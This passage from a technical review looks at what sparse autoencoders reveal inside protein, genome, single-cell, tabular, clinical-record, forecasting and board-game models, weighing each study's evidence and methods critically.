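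The method also worked on specialised images. In three pairs of butterfly subspecies that mimic each other, three to five of the five latents that best separated each pair matched wing traits that biologists already use. One of the paper's authors judged the matches, and the rate applies only to the top-ranked latents. On photographs of fish with ten labelled body parts, a Matryoshka TopK autoencoder covered 70% of the parts with a mean average precision of 0.543, both higher than on ADE20K. Its purity was 0.501, far below the 0.788 on ADE20K. Which dataset seems to have the more interpretable latents therefore depends on the measure, even with the same type of autoencoder and the same image model.

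## What do sparse autoencoders find in protein, genome and cell models?

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 common amino acids. A protein language model treats each letter as a token and learns to predict hidden letters from those on both sides. The training data don't include any information about what proteins do, yet structure-prediction programs such as ESMFold use the model's activations to predict how a chain folds. Most of the protein studies below use ESM-2, a family of protein language models from Meta.

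Biology also has independent labels for checking features, which ordinary text mostly lacks. Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of the UniProt protein database, records which residues bind a metal, take part in a chemical reaction or belong to a known domain (a section of the chain that folds and works as a unit). Curators wrote these labels without reference to any autoencoder, whereas language-model studies usually rely on machine-written descriptions.

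### Matching latents to Swiss-Prot

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters. Each layer outputs 320 numbers per residue, and each dictionary had 10,240 latents. They compared the latents with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts using F1, which combines precision and recall, but first had to change how they measured recall.

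One latent shows why. It fires at two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision is perfect, but the labelled domain is hundreds of residues long, so its recall is 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore kept precision per residue but counted recall per domain:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains in which the latent fires at least once}}{\text{all domains with the label}}.$$

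The same latent's recall and F1 are now both 1. A match required an F1 above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on a separate set of 25,000.

Latents matched 143 concepts and raw neurons matched 15. In the best layer for each, Simon and Zou counted 2,548 matches for latents and 46 for neurons. The difference is smaller as a share of all latents or neurons. The 46 matches come to about 14% of the 320 neurons, while less than 20% of the latents match a Swiss-Prot concept. (The 2,548 matches would be 25% of the dictionary, but according to the methods section they are pairs of latents and concepts, so some latents probably appear more than once.) A single latent is therefore only slightly more likely than a single neuron to match a concept, and the dictionary's advantage is that it covers many more concepts.

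Dictionaries trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights matched none of these concepts, so having 32 times as many latents as neurons doesn't by itself explain why the latents did better. The figures come from unusually good dictionaries, because Simon and Zou trained 20 per layer and kept the one with the best match for the most concepts.

Simon and Zou then tested whether ESM-2 uses some of these latents. In collagen, every third residue is glycine, and three latents fire on that repeating pattern. They took a short chain with a visible glycine and a hidden residue three places later, and raised the three latents only at the visible glycine. The model's predicted probability of glycine went up at the hidden position too. Raising latents that fire on glycine in general changed the prediction only at the edited position. In a longer chain, the effect of the three latents returned at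 every third position and faded by about the fifth hidden one.

The later layers evidently use these directions as a signal to continue the pattern. But Simon and Zou tried only a few sequences, and chose glycine repeats because the outcome is easy to measure. They did not run this test on the latents for binding sites or catalytic domains, the more interesting part of the catalogue.

### Larger protein models

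*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used Simon and Zou's method to compare ESM-2 models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Each dictionary had 20,480 latents and was checked for matches with 476 concepts. Dictionaries for the larger model matched 233 concepts. For the smaller model, a TopK dictionary matched 95 and a Matryoshka dictionary matched 72. The labels, scoring and number of latents were the same, so most of the difference probably comes from what the larger model learned, though its activations also have more dimensions. This is some of the best evidence that the matches reflect more than the input sequence.

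Other studies examined which kinds of latent are common. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that ESM-2 represents a protein with a mixture of generic latents and latents specific to one protein family, a group of proteins with a common ancestor. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Claude to compare latents with known properties of each protein. The most common matches were protein families and certain functions, including metabolic processes, according to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. Members of a family have similar sequences, so family is also one of the easiest properties to identify from a sequence without a neural network.

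The largest annotated dictionary is for ESMC-6B, a protein model with 6 billion parameters that EvolutionaryScale and Biohub released in January 2026. The dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active on each residue. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that a group of GPT-5 agents described every latent. The agents classed 3,096 latents as structural motifs, 2,984 as binding sites for small molecules and 1,189 as catalytic.

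These descriptions make the dictionary searchable, but having one for every latent doesn't mean every latent is interpretable. A language model will usually produce a plausible description even for a latent that fires more or less at random, so the descriptions need testing. Simon and Zou tested descriptions of 1,200 of their latents. Claude described each latent, then predicted its peak activation in other proteins, and the median correlation between predicted and measured peaks was 0.72. Claude could read the database entries for those proteins, so the result shows that known facts about a protein predict how strongly a latent fires somewhere in it, but not that the description identifies the right residues.

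Hu and colleagues tested the ESMC latents by training a simple classifier on them to sort 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 classes. They compared it with a classifier that used only three-letter strings from the sequence, and with BLASTp, a standard program that finds the most similar known protein.

| Method | Correct class |
|---|---|
| Three-letter strings | 57.3% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% |
| Latents, active or not | 78.9% |
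| Latents, with activation strengths added | 85.6% |

A classifier can reach most of this accuracy from the sequence without a neural network. The latents helped more in a harder test, in which Hu and colleagues left a whole class out of training and then predicted which of seven broad types its enzymes belonged to. Classifiers using the latents were right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for those using the strings and 14.3% for chance. So the latents carry information about chemistry that short strings don't. But the comparison included no classifier trained on ESMC's raw activations, so it can't show what the autoencoder added. The classifiers also didn't use GPT-5's descriptions, so their accuracy is little evidence of whether the descriptions are right.

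### A prophage latent in Evo 2

Genome models read DNA instead of amino acids. The Evo 2 team trained a sparse autoencoder on their genome model and reported a latent for prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested that latent on every genome in its test set. The latent fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired in the wrong places.

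After a clustering step, the latent's average score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A classifier trained for the task on Evo 2 scored 0.680, so the latent did well for a direction that an autoencoder found without any prophage labels. However, its uneven performance would be hard to see in a few well-chosen genomes, and testing one latent doesn't show how many others would do as well.

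Some DNA latents may be simpler. *Benchmarking DNA large language models on quadruplexes* applied an autoencoder to models of DNA that folds into four-stranded structures, and predicted that the dictionary would consist of short strings of DNA letters. Not all of the latents appeared consistently in the four-stranded patterns. Even a latent that did appear consistently would describe something already visible in the input.

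### Cell models and gene lists

Single-cell models take measurements of how active each gene is in one cell. Geneformer's input is a list of the cell's genes in order of activity, while scGPT's input also includes the measured values. Researchers usually check latents against an outside database, the Gene Ontology, which lists the genes involved in each biological process. They take the genes most strongly associated with a latent and test whether genes from one process appear among them more often than expected by chance.

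Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, ran this test on Geneformer and a smaller model, multiDGD. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* ran it on AIDO.Cell. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, ran it on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT and added four other databases.

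| Study | Model | Active latents with an annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster | multiDGD | 82% |
| Schuster | Geneformer | 75% |
| *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity* | AIDO.Cell | 64% |
| Kendiukhov | Geneformer | 52% |
| Kendiukhov | scGPT | 31% |

The highest rates are not the most informative. In Schuster's study, active multiDGD latents averaged 95 terms each, and some terms applied to more than 2,500 latents. A term shared by that many latents does little to identify any one of them. Schuster also accepted any term with a p-value below 0.01, whereas Kendiukhov looked only at each latent's top 20 genes and limited the expected share of false matches to 5%. These differences help explain why the two studies report different rates for Geneformer, though they also used different versions of the model and different cells.

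Schuster's multiDGD results raise a further doubt. That model describes each cell with only 20 numbers, which the autoencoder turned into 5,318 active latents. Some of these corresponded to recognisable groups of cells, such as particular types of B cell, but 20 numbers seem unlikely to contain thousands of separate biological concepts.

Schuster also simulated gene data from known hidden variables. Autoencoders almost perfectly recovered the variables that acted directly on the simulated genes, but no single latent represented the original variables further back. They recovered the known variables no better than principal component analysis and two similar classical methods did. Schuster still thinks autoencoders have an advantage in finding variables that nobody thought to look for.

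Latents look less interpretable to a human expert than the gene lists suggest. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, showed an immunologist 20 latents and 20 neurons from each of two models, scGPT and scVI, without saying which were latents and which were neurons. To find the genes that drive a latent, the team took a cell that activates it and replaced one gene's value at a time with the value from a similar cell that does not. The expert could interpret more latents than neurons, but for nearly half of the latents, neither the expert nor an automated search of the Gene Ontology found an interpretation.

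Some latents also represent technical differences between experiments instead of biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports both kinds of latent in scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. An earlier version of the study adds that latents often failed to represent a cell type in a way that generalized across datasets. Editing the latents reduced the unwanted technical effects, so they do influence the models' output.

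### Organised knowledge, little regulation

Kendiukhov's study is the most thorough of the cell studies and includes a test that the latents could clearly fail. It used TopK autoencoders with 4,608 latents for each of Geneformer's 18 layers and 2,048 for each of scGPT's 12. Many latents had coherent gene lists. For example, the top genes of one latent in Geneformer's first layer were CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, all involved in cell division.

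Kendiukhov tested whether such latents affect Geneformer's output by setting 50 well-annotated ones to zero in a later layer, one at a time. The output typically changed 2.36 times as much for genes in the latent's annotation as for other genes, and the ratio was 114.5 for the most specific latent. In the same experiment on scGPT, the typical ratio was 0.98, or almost no difference. That result is hard to interpret because Kendiukhov had not kept the original expression values for scGPT and set every gene's value to 1 instead.

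The harder test was whether Geneformer represented gene regulation. The activity of two genes can rise and fall together without either controlling the other, and a model trained only to fill in or predict gene activity might learn just those correlations. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time, including genes for 48 transcription factors (proteins that turn other genes up or down) with known targets. If Geneformer represented regulation, suppressing a factor should have changed the latents associated with its targets.

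Of 100 suppressed genes, 92 changed at least one latent, so the activations did reflect most of the suppressions. But the change matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. Kendiukhov had trained these autoencoders on a single line of leukaemia cells, so he trained new ones on a mix that added immune, kidney and lung cells. The number of matches rose to 5 of 48, but none of the original three were among them. Because the two sets don't overlap, some or all of the matches may well be luck.

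Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not in the autoencoder. His earlier study supports this, since it found that the attention weights of both models also reflected genes that vary together. But the new autoencoders differed only in their training data, and a dictionary with the same design, width and number of active latents could still miss regulatory information that the activations contain. On average, only 2.54 latents responded to each suppressed gene, which leaves little to compare with a list of targets, and that list is incomplete. A classifier trained to predict the targets from raw activations would better distinguish a limit in Geneformer from one in the autoencoder.

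Kendiukhov's claim about superposition is weaker. He reports that Geneformer packs 82,525 biological concepts into 1,152 dimensions, but that figure adds up the active latents of all 18 layers. Within a layer, there are four latents per dimension because he chose that ratio.

He also reports that 99.8% of the latents are invisible to singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, because none of its top 50 directions has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with them. But if latents are nearly at right angles to one another, as these are on average, each direction can be that close to at most about two of them. Fifty directions could therefore match at most about 100 of a layer's 4,608 latents, so roughly 98% would count as invisible whatever Geneformer had learned.

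### What a match with an annotation proves

Some annotations are little more than patterns in the sequence. GPT-5 described one ESMC latent as detecting the Walker A motif, which binds phosphate and consists of a glycine, any four residues, another glycine, a lysine, and then a serine or threonine. An ordinary text search can find that pattern. Gene lists have a similar weakness. The genes for cell division rise and fall together in the raw measurements, so any method that groups genes by their joint behaviour will probably rediscover cell division. Kendiukhov's results fit this reading, since they showed the processes but not the regulation.

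Testing on held-out proteins is a weaker check than it seems, because Simon and Zou split their proteins at random and close relatives could end up in both halves. Curators also assign many Swiss-Prot labels because a protein resembles an already studied one. A latent that detects a protein family can therefore match a function label without representing how the function works. To show that a latent represents more than the family, a study needs baselines like Hu and colleagues' string counts and BLASTp, which most annotation studies don't include.

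*ProtSAE* (2025) uses annotations while training the autoencoder, to keep different concepts in separate latents. This may well make the dictionary more useful, but a match with those concepts is no longer an independent discovery. Laboratory measurements avoid this problem. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined mutations that change one amino acid. Mutations that silenced an annotated latent at more positions caused a greater loss of protein function in experiments, although the autoencoder had no access to those results. This links the latents to real effects on proteins, but it doesn't confirm each latent's label, because a damaging mutation might silence many latents at once.

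Latents that match nothing in the databases are harder to judge, partly because the databases have large gaps. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 entries in 2025. In Simon and Zou's study, how well a latent matched Swiss-Prot was barely correlated (0.11) with how well Claude's description predicted its activation, so many unmatched latents follow some describable pattern.

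Latents without a matching annotation can also matter to the network. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov removed 4,065 latents one at a time from a Geneformer layer and counted how many latents in later layers changed. Of the 20 latents with the most effects, eight (40%) had no annotation, compared with 46% of all the latents he tested. Unannotated latents were therefore not especially influential, but his warning against studying only annotated ones is fair.

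A latent that matches no known annotation is not necessarily a discovery. Kendiukhov found that at least 95% of unannotated latents tend to fire alongside annotated ones, but he notes that his groups of co-firing latents were so broad that nearly every latent belonged to one. A more convincing case is a latent in Simon and Zou's study that fires on the Nudix box, a short motif in certain enzymes. It also fired on a protein that lacks this label in Swiss-Prot, which would normally count as an error. However, a second database, InterPro, lists the motif for that protein. Another of their latents may mark binding sites in bacterial enzymes that have no binding-site labels, but Simon and Zou say these sites still need validation.

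## Does the method work on tabular, clinical-record and time-series models?

People often want neural networks to make predictions from tables, hospital records or sensor readings. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on models of all three, but there are few studies. These data mostly lack an equivalent of Swiss-Prot, the database of protein annotations, so checking what a latent means is harder than it is for protein models.

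### What one activation describes

Each activation in a language model belongs to a readable token, but what an activation represents in a tabular model depends on the design. A simple classifier produces one activation per row. TabPFN is a transformer that takes a whole labelled table as input and predicts the labels of new rows without further training, and what each of its activations represents has changed between versions. The first version treated each row as a token, according to *TabICLv2* (2026). Version 2 has a vector for every cell and another for the row's label, as Gupta, Sethi and Kumar explain in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026). TabPFN-3 combines each row into a single vector again, according to *When Does Depth Help?* (2026).

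Clinical-record models often process a patient's history as a sequence of events, such as a high troponin result (a sign of heart damage) or a dose of warfarin (a blood thinner). The activation for one event also carries information about earlier ones, so a latent that fires on a sodium test may represent something other than sodium. Forecasting models process series of numbers. Chronos, which adapts a language-model architecture, rescales each value and assigns it to one of 4,096 bins, while PatchTST cuts each variable's series into short segments.

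Latents in these models are harder to interpret than latents in text models. If the strongest examples for a text latent all mention koalas, a reader can see what they have in common. The strongest examples for a forecasting latent are pieces of curves, and one piece may be rising, jagged and close to a peak at the same time. Researchers therefore tend to compute a few shape statistics, such as slope and volatility, and name the latent after the one it correlates with best, so they can only give it a name that describes a statistic they chose to compute. Table columns have names, but a latent that fires for ages below 37.5 matches no concept that people use. For hospital data, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, point out that nobody can find the pattern without knowing which of hundreds of variables to look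 at, and over which hours.

### Decision rules in XNNTab

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, built a sparse autoencoder into a tabular classifier. They first train an ordinary neural network on one dataset and then train the autoencoder on the activations $h$ of its last hidden layer. Finally, they retrain the output weights $W$ to work from the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The decoder $M^\top$ and the output layer are both linear, so they merge into one:

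$$W\hat{h} = (WM^\top)\,z.$$

Each class score is then a weighted sum of the latents $z$, and the weights show how much each latent counts for or against a class.

The table compares F1 averaged over classes on seven datasets. The second column gives the better score from two interpretable models, logistic regression and a decision tree. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, is a standard black-box method for tabular data.

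| Dataset | Best simple model | XNNTab | Original network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Churn (bank customers) | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Spambase (email) | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Covertype (forests) | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
| Gesture | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 |
| Car | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

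XNNTab beats the simple models on six datasets and nearly ties on the seventh. It also scores within 0.01 of the network it started from, so adding the autoencoder barely reduces performance. That is useful in practice, but any dictionary that preserves the activations well enough would give the same result, whether or not its latents mean anything.

Elhadri and colleagues use decision rules as evidence of what each latent means. For each latent, they take the rows that activate it most and run Skope-rules, a program that searches for a rule that selects only such rows. On Adult, a set of census records, one latent's rule is "aged 20 or under and working at most 24 hours a week". The rules average 2.4 conditions across the datasets, and they call the latents monosemantic.

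We can learn little about the latents from how short the rules are, because Skope-rules can't produce a rule with more than three conditions under the default settings that Elhadri and colleagues used. The longest rules they report have three. For each dataset, they also chose the activation cut-off that gave the largest number of latents a rule.

A rule can also miss most of what a latent responds to. Elhadri and colleagues required that a rule fit no rows other than those that strongly activate the latent, but not that it fit all of those rows. One Adult latent has a rule for women aged 18 or under who work at most 24 hours a week, which covers only 236 of its 978 such rows. Coverage ranges from 24% to 82% in their Adult examples and from 31% to 56% on Spambase. A latent that fired for both teenagers with part-time jobs and wealthy retired investors could therefore get a rule that describes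 only the teenagers.

Skope-rules would probably find a short rule for almost any sparse unit over a few columns. A ReLU latent responds only on one side of a boundary, so the rows that activate it most tend to have extreme values, such as the youngest people or those with the largest capital gains. In a table of about 15 columns, two or three conditions are often enough to isolate part of such a group. Running Skope-rules on the original neurons and on random directions would be an obvious check, but the paper's main text reports neither.

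The dictionary is not very sparse either. In the earlier *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), the same team found that about 30 of 64 latents were active on an average row of the Adult dataset, and acknowledged that several rules were redundant. Three latents have nearly the same rule for unmarried people with limited education, with age limits of 37.5, 34.5 and 31.5. This looks more like one gradual property cut at several points than three concepts.

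### What is known inside TabPFN

XNNTab trains a new network for every dataset. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN learns from a large collection of tables, usually synthetic, and then makes predictions on new ones, so it resembles a language model more closely. A search of preprints in December 2026 found no sparse autoencoder trained on a tabular foundation model. Researchers have learned about TabPFN's activations through simpler methods.

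Gupta and colleagues used probes, small models trained to read a quantity from TabPFN's activations. They generated tables in which the target was $z = \alpha x + \beta y$ and tried to recover the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When each pair of weights had its own table, the probe failed even on its training data. It succeeded when one large table contained all the pairs, with an extra column indicating which pair applied. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the successful probe recognised the pair instead of reading the weights, and conclude that TabPFN encodes the weights differently from table to table.

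The comparison is imperfect because the first probe read all the rows at once and the second read one row at a time. But if the conclusion is right, a latent trained on one table could mean something else on another, and a single dictionary for TabPFN might not be possible.

A second result does not establish that TabPFN computes $z = ab + c$ by multiplying first and then adding. Gupta and colleagues infer this order because a linear probe recovered the product $ab$ from the middle layers. But $ab = z - c$, so a linear probe can recover the product wherever the activations contain both $z$ and $c$. Other probes in the same study recovered both from about layer 5.

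*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for single TabPFN neurons that respond to one concept. It used emergency-department records, with diagnosis codes as the concepts, and for each code ranked 2,304 neurons by how much their activity reveals about it. If a share $p$ of the neurons rank at least as high as a given neuron, that neuron's surprisal for the code is $-\log p$. Its selectivity is the fraction of its total surprisal across codes that comes from a single code, so a neuron tied to only one code would score 1.

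The highest selectivity was 0.73, and the best neuron was statistically significant in two of four prediction tasks. The 0.73 neuron matched congenital malformations, but the inputs most closely related to its activity were past intensive-care admissions, heart rate and an underactive thyroid, which hardly suggest that concept. Most neurons matched no code. Either superposition or a network that does not represent diagnosis codes at all would produce this result, and Knauer and Rodner did not train a dictionary that might distinguish these explanations.

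### Clinical records

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* applied the method to a transformer trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and used a language model to interpret the latents. The study reports that the latents group conditions differently from the official diagnosis codes, and that single latents may correspond to known syndromes. The latents' activity agreed with diagnosis labels held out for testing, and changing some latents affected others in later layers. Agreement with a diagnosis is a fairly easy test, however, because a latent that only detects insulin doses would agree with a diagnosis of diabetes.

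In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) studied FlatASCEND, a small transformer that predicts a patient's next clinical event, using TopK dictionaries of 3,072 latents with 16 active at a time. On outpatient records, 45.7% of latents at the input fired on a single type of event. By layer 6 only 0.5% did, and the average latent fired on about 30 types. Sainsbury and colleagues interpret this as a progression from events to clinical concepts. For example, one layer-6 latent responds to high troponin together with a high white-cell count.

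Latents that mix unrelated events would produce the same trend. As evidence against such mixing, Sainsbury and colleagues report that 92.2% of layer-6 latents had more than half of their activations in one category. But the categories are broad, such as "laboratory test" and "medication". If more than half of all events were laboratory tests, a latent that fired at random would also meet that threshold.

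They also trained simple classifiers to predict death. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. eICU contains intensive-care records from 208 hospitals, and INSPECT contains outpatient records.

| Records used | Latents | Raw activations | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
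| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The latents did worse than the raw activations every time, and on two of the three datasets they did worse than counting events without any neural network. They did better only when the classifiers saw the entire record, which can include events that reveal the outcome, such as an order for comfort care.

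Yeo and colleagues designed an autoencoder for intensive-care data. Each latent covers a few variables within learned time windows, and a penalty pushes it towards variables from a single organ system. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of 30 sampled labels, with averages of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. Without the time windows and the grouping by organ system, the share of coherent latents dropped from 91.9% to 36.9%, but the latents explained the model's predictions about as well. Much of the readability therefore comes from the autoencoder's design, so it is not evidence that the network organises its knowledge by organ system, though it may still be what a doctor wants from an explanation.

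### Ablation in Chronos

In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder on the time series themselves and use it to explain a forecasting model without access to the model's activations. The autoencoder's latents therefore can't show what the model represents internally.

*Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* decomposes activations and reports latents that match coherent patterns over time. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) makes the most detailed claims. Mishra trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents at six points in the large version of Chronos, then named latents by their correlations with known properties of synthetic series. Only 17.2% received a name. In a middle layer, Mishra named 1,024 latents as detectors of upward jumps and fewer than ten as detectors of downward jumps. A model that tracks sudden changes should need both,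 so the latents named for upward jumps may be responding to something simpler, such as the height of the series.

Mishra then deleted latents one at a time and measured the change in forecast error on ETT, a benchmark of electricity-transformer readings. Each of the 392 deletions, across three layers, made the forecasts worse. Mishra concludes that the latents carry information the model uses and that mechanistic interpretability transfers to forecasting models.

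This uniform result could have a less interesting cause. Mishra replaced the activation $x$ with a reconstruction that lacked latent $j$, written $\hat{x}_{-j}$ here. If $C$ is the forecast error and the baseline is the untouched model, as the paper's description suggests, the measured change has two parts:

$$C(\hat{x}_{-j}) - C(x) = \big[C(\hat{x}_{-j}) - C(\hat{x})\big] + \big[C(\hat{x}) - C(x)\big].$$

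Only the first part depends on which latent is deleted. The second comes from using an imperfect reconstruction. If the second part is large, deleting any latent looks harmful, even one that does nothing.

The results from the last encoder layer fit this explanation well. Across 200 separate deletions, the error rose by 2.37 on average and by 2.44 at most, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Two hundred latents are unlikely to be almost equally important. When Mishra deleted them cumulatively, up to all 200, the error stayed flat, at 3.59 and then 3.58. In a smaller run, deleting 64 latents reduced it from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that this layer contains latents poorly suited to the benchmark, but that wouldn't explain why deleting each one alone seemed to raise the error.

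In the middle layer, deleting one latent raised the error by 38.61, while the median increase was 1.26. A fixed increase from every deletion can't explain that difference, but the size of the latent's contribution might. Deleting a latent with a large contribution gives the later layers an activation unlike any in training, which can ruin a forecast whatever the latent represents. Deleting 64 latents together in the same layer brought the error to only 25.32, less than the increase from that single deletion. If deletion only removed information, deleting more latents should not do less damage.

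Mishra's paper doesn't compare deleting a latent with a random change of similar size, so its 392 positive results don't establish that Chronos uses these latents as units. A researcher can make this comparison by subtracting a random vector of the same length as the latent's contribution, or by deleting randomly chosen latents of similar total size. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses the second method, adding random latents to the set to be deleted until their combined contribution has the same length as the one under test. If the random deletions do as much damage, the experiment shows only that the network is sensitive to disturbance.

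Latents can pass this kind of test. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that deleting Gemma 2 2B latents that each respond to a single token did more damage than deleting random latents of similar strength at the same positions. This held even for the quarter of latents with the weakest activations.

The chosen clinical latents did not clearly outperform random ones. Warfarin raises INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, and FlatASCEND partly reproduces this effect when it simulates patients. Sainsbury and colleagues suppressed latents for high INR and compared the result with 10 to 20 random sets of the same number of latents. The largest change in the simulated effect was −0.140, while the random sets averaged −0.055 and ranged from −0.14 to 0.02. The effects of the chosen latents did not fall clearly outside the random range in any of four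 experiments. Three of the four avoided reconstruction error with the same kind of edit that Stevens and colleagues used on vision models, which cut the noise by a factor of about 86.

The best available comparison for forecasting is in *TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026), which decomposed PatchTST with an autoencoder that has some latents shared by all variables and others reserved for each variable. Liu and Xie selected latents that track slope or volatility and paired each with a control that fires about as often but tracks the pattern less closely. They measured every deletion against the full reconstruction, which excludes the constant error that the reconstruction itself adds. Deleting the selected shared latents changed the forecasts 2.04 to 2.40 times as much as deleting their controls, on three ETT datasets. For the reserved latents, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30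 on the others. Liu and Xie tested only a few hand-picked latents and matched the controls on how often they fire, not on how much they contribute, so differences in contribution size may still explain part of the effect.

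## What do sparse autoencoders find in game-playing and robot-control networks?

Unlike most time series, board games have rules that determine the exact position after every move, so a program can label each activation with the contents of every square. Robot simulators provide similar labels for the arm and the objects around it. Researchers can therefore check latents against many known facts without annotating anything by hand.

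People often group three kinds of game-playing and robot-control network together. Sequence models learn to continue a written record of a game, much as a language model continues a text, and get no reward for winning. Reinforcement-learning agents act and learn from the rewards that follow. Robot policies learn mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so their training is closer to a sequence model's than to an agent's.

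| Network | How it learned | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Othello transformers | Continuing the records of 16 million human chess games or 20 million random Othello games | Sequence model |
| Sokoban agent | Rewards for solving puzzles | Reinforcement learning |
| Leela Chess Zero | Games against itself | Reinforcement learning |
| Game of Hidden Rules agent | Imitation of correct moves, then rewards | Reinforcement learning after a supervised start |
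| OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ | Mostly imitation of demonstrations | Robot policy |

### Board squares as known answers

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two eight-layer transformers, one for chess and one for Othello. Each network receives only a list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", but linear probes can recover the state of almost every square from its activations. The networks evidently compute the board state, so a good dictionary should represent it too. The team trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on the sixth layer's activations, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents each.

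The known answers are yes-or-no statements such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of them (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and Othello has 128. The first measure, coverage, finds the single latent that best predicts each statement $g$ and averages the F1 scores:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

Here $G$ is the set of statements, and $\phi_{i,t}$ counts latent $i$ as active when it exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum.

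The second measure, board reconstruction, uses all the latents together. In 1,000 games, the researchers recorded, for each latent, which statements were true at least 95% of the time when it fired. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that a piece was on a square whenever any latent linked to that statement fired, then computed the F1 score of the predicted board.

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a white knight stands on f3 in 1,000 positions, and ten latents each fire on a different 100 of those positions and nowhere else. Each latent has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, so the best F1 for "white knight on f3" is 0.18. Together the ten latents cover all 1,000 positions, so the reconstruction is perfect. Many of the chess latents respond to combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3.

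| Best score | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, autoencoder | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Chess, linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Othello, autoencoder | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Othello, linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights scored far lower, so these results depend on what the networks learned. (The paper's appendix gives lower chess scores for the trained network, 0.41 and 0.67, without explaining the difference.)

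The dictionary therefore represents most of the board, but usually not with one latent per piece and square. The probes show that the activations contain a usable direction for each square, so the sparsity objective is probably part of the reason that latents combine pieces. If each latent stood for one piece, a position with 30 pieces would need 30 active latents, and a latent for a common pair reduces that number by one.

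Karvonen and colleagues also tested statements about tactics in chess. The table gives F1 scores for a selection.

| Statement about the player to move | Linear probe | Best single latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Could give check next move | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The probes suggest different causes for the dictionary's apparent failures in the last two rows. The activations contain good information about possible checks, but the dictionary failed to isolate it. The probe also does poorly on forks, so the network may not represent them along a single direction. Most fields have no such probes, so a missing latent there could have either cause.

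The choice of statements can also greatly inflate an autoencoder's score. When Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces still on their starting squares, an autoencoder on the chess network's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01. With those pieces included, its score rose to 0.52, because early in a game the length of the move list is enough to guess where most pieces are.

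### Eight types of autoencoder on one network

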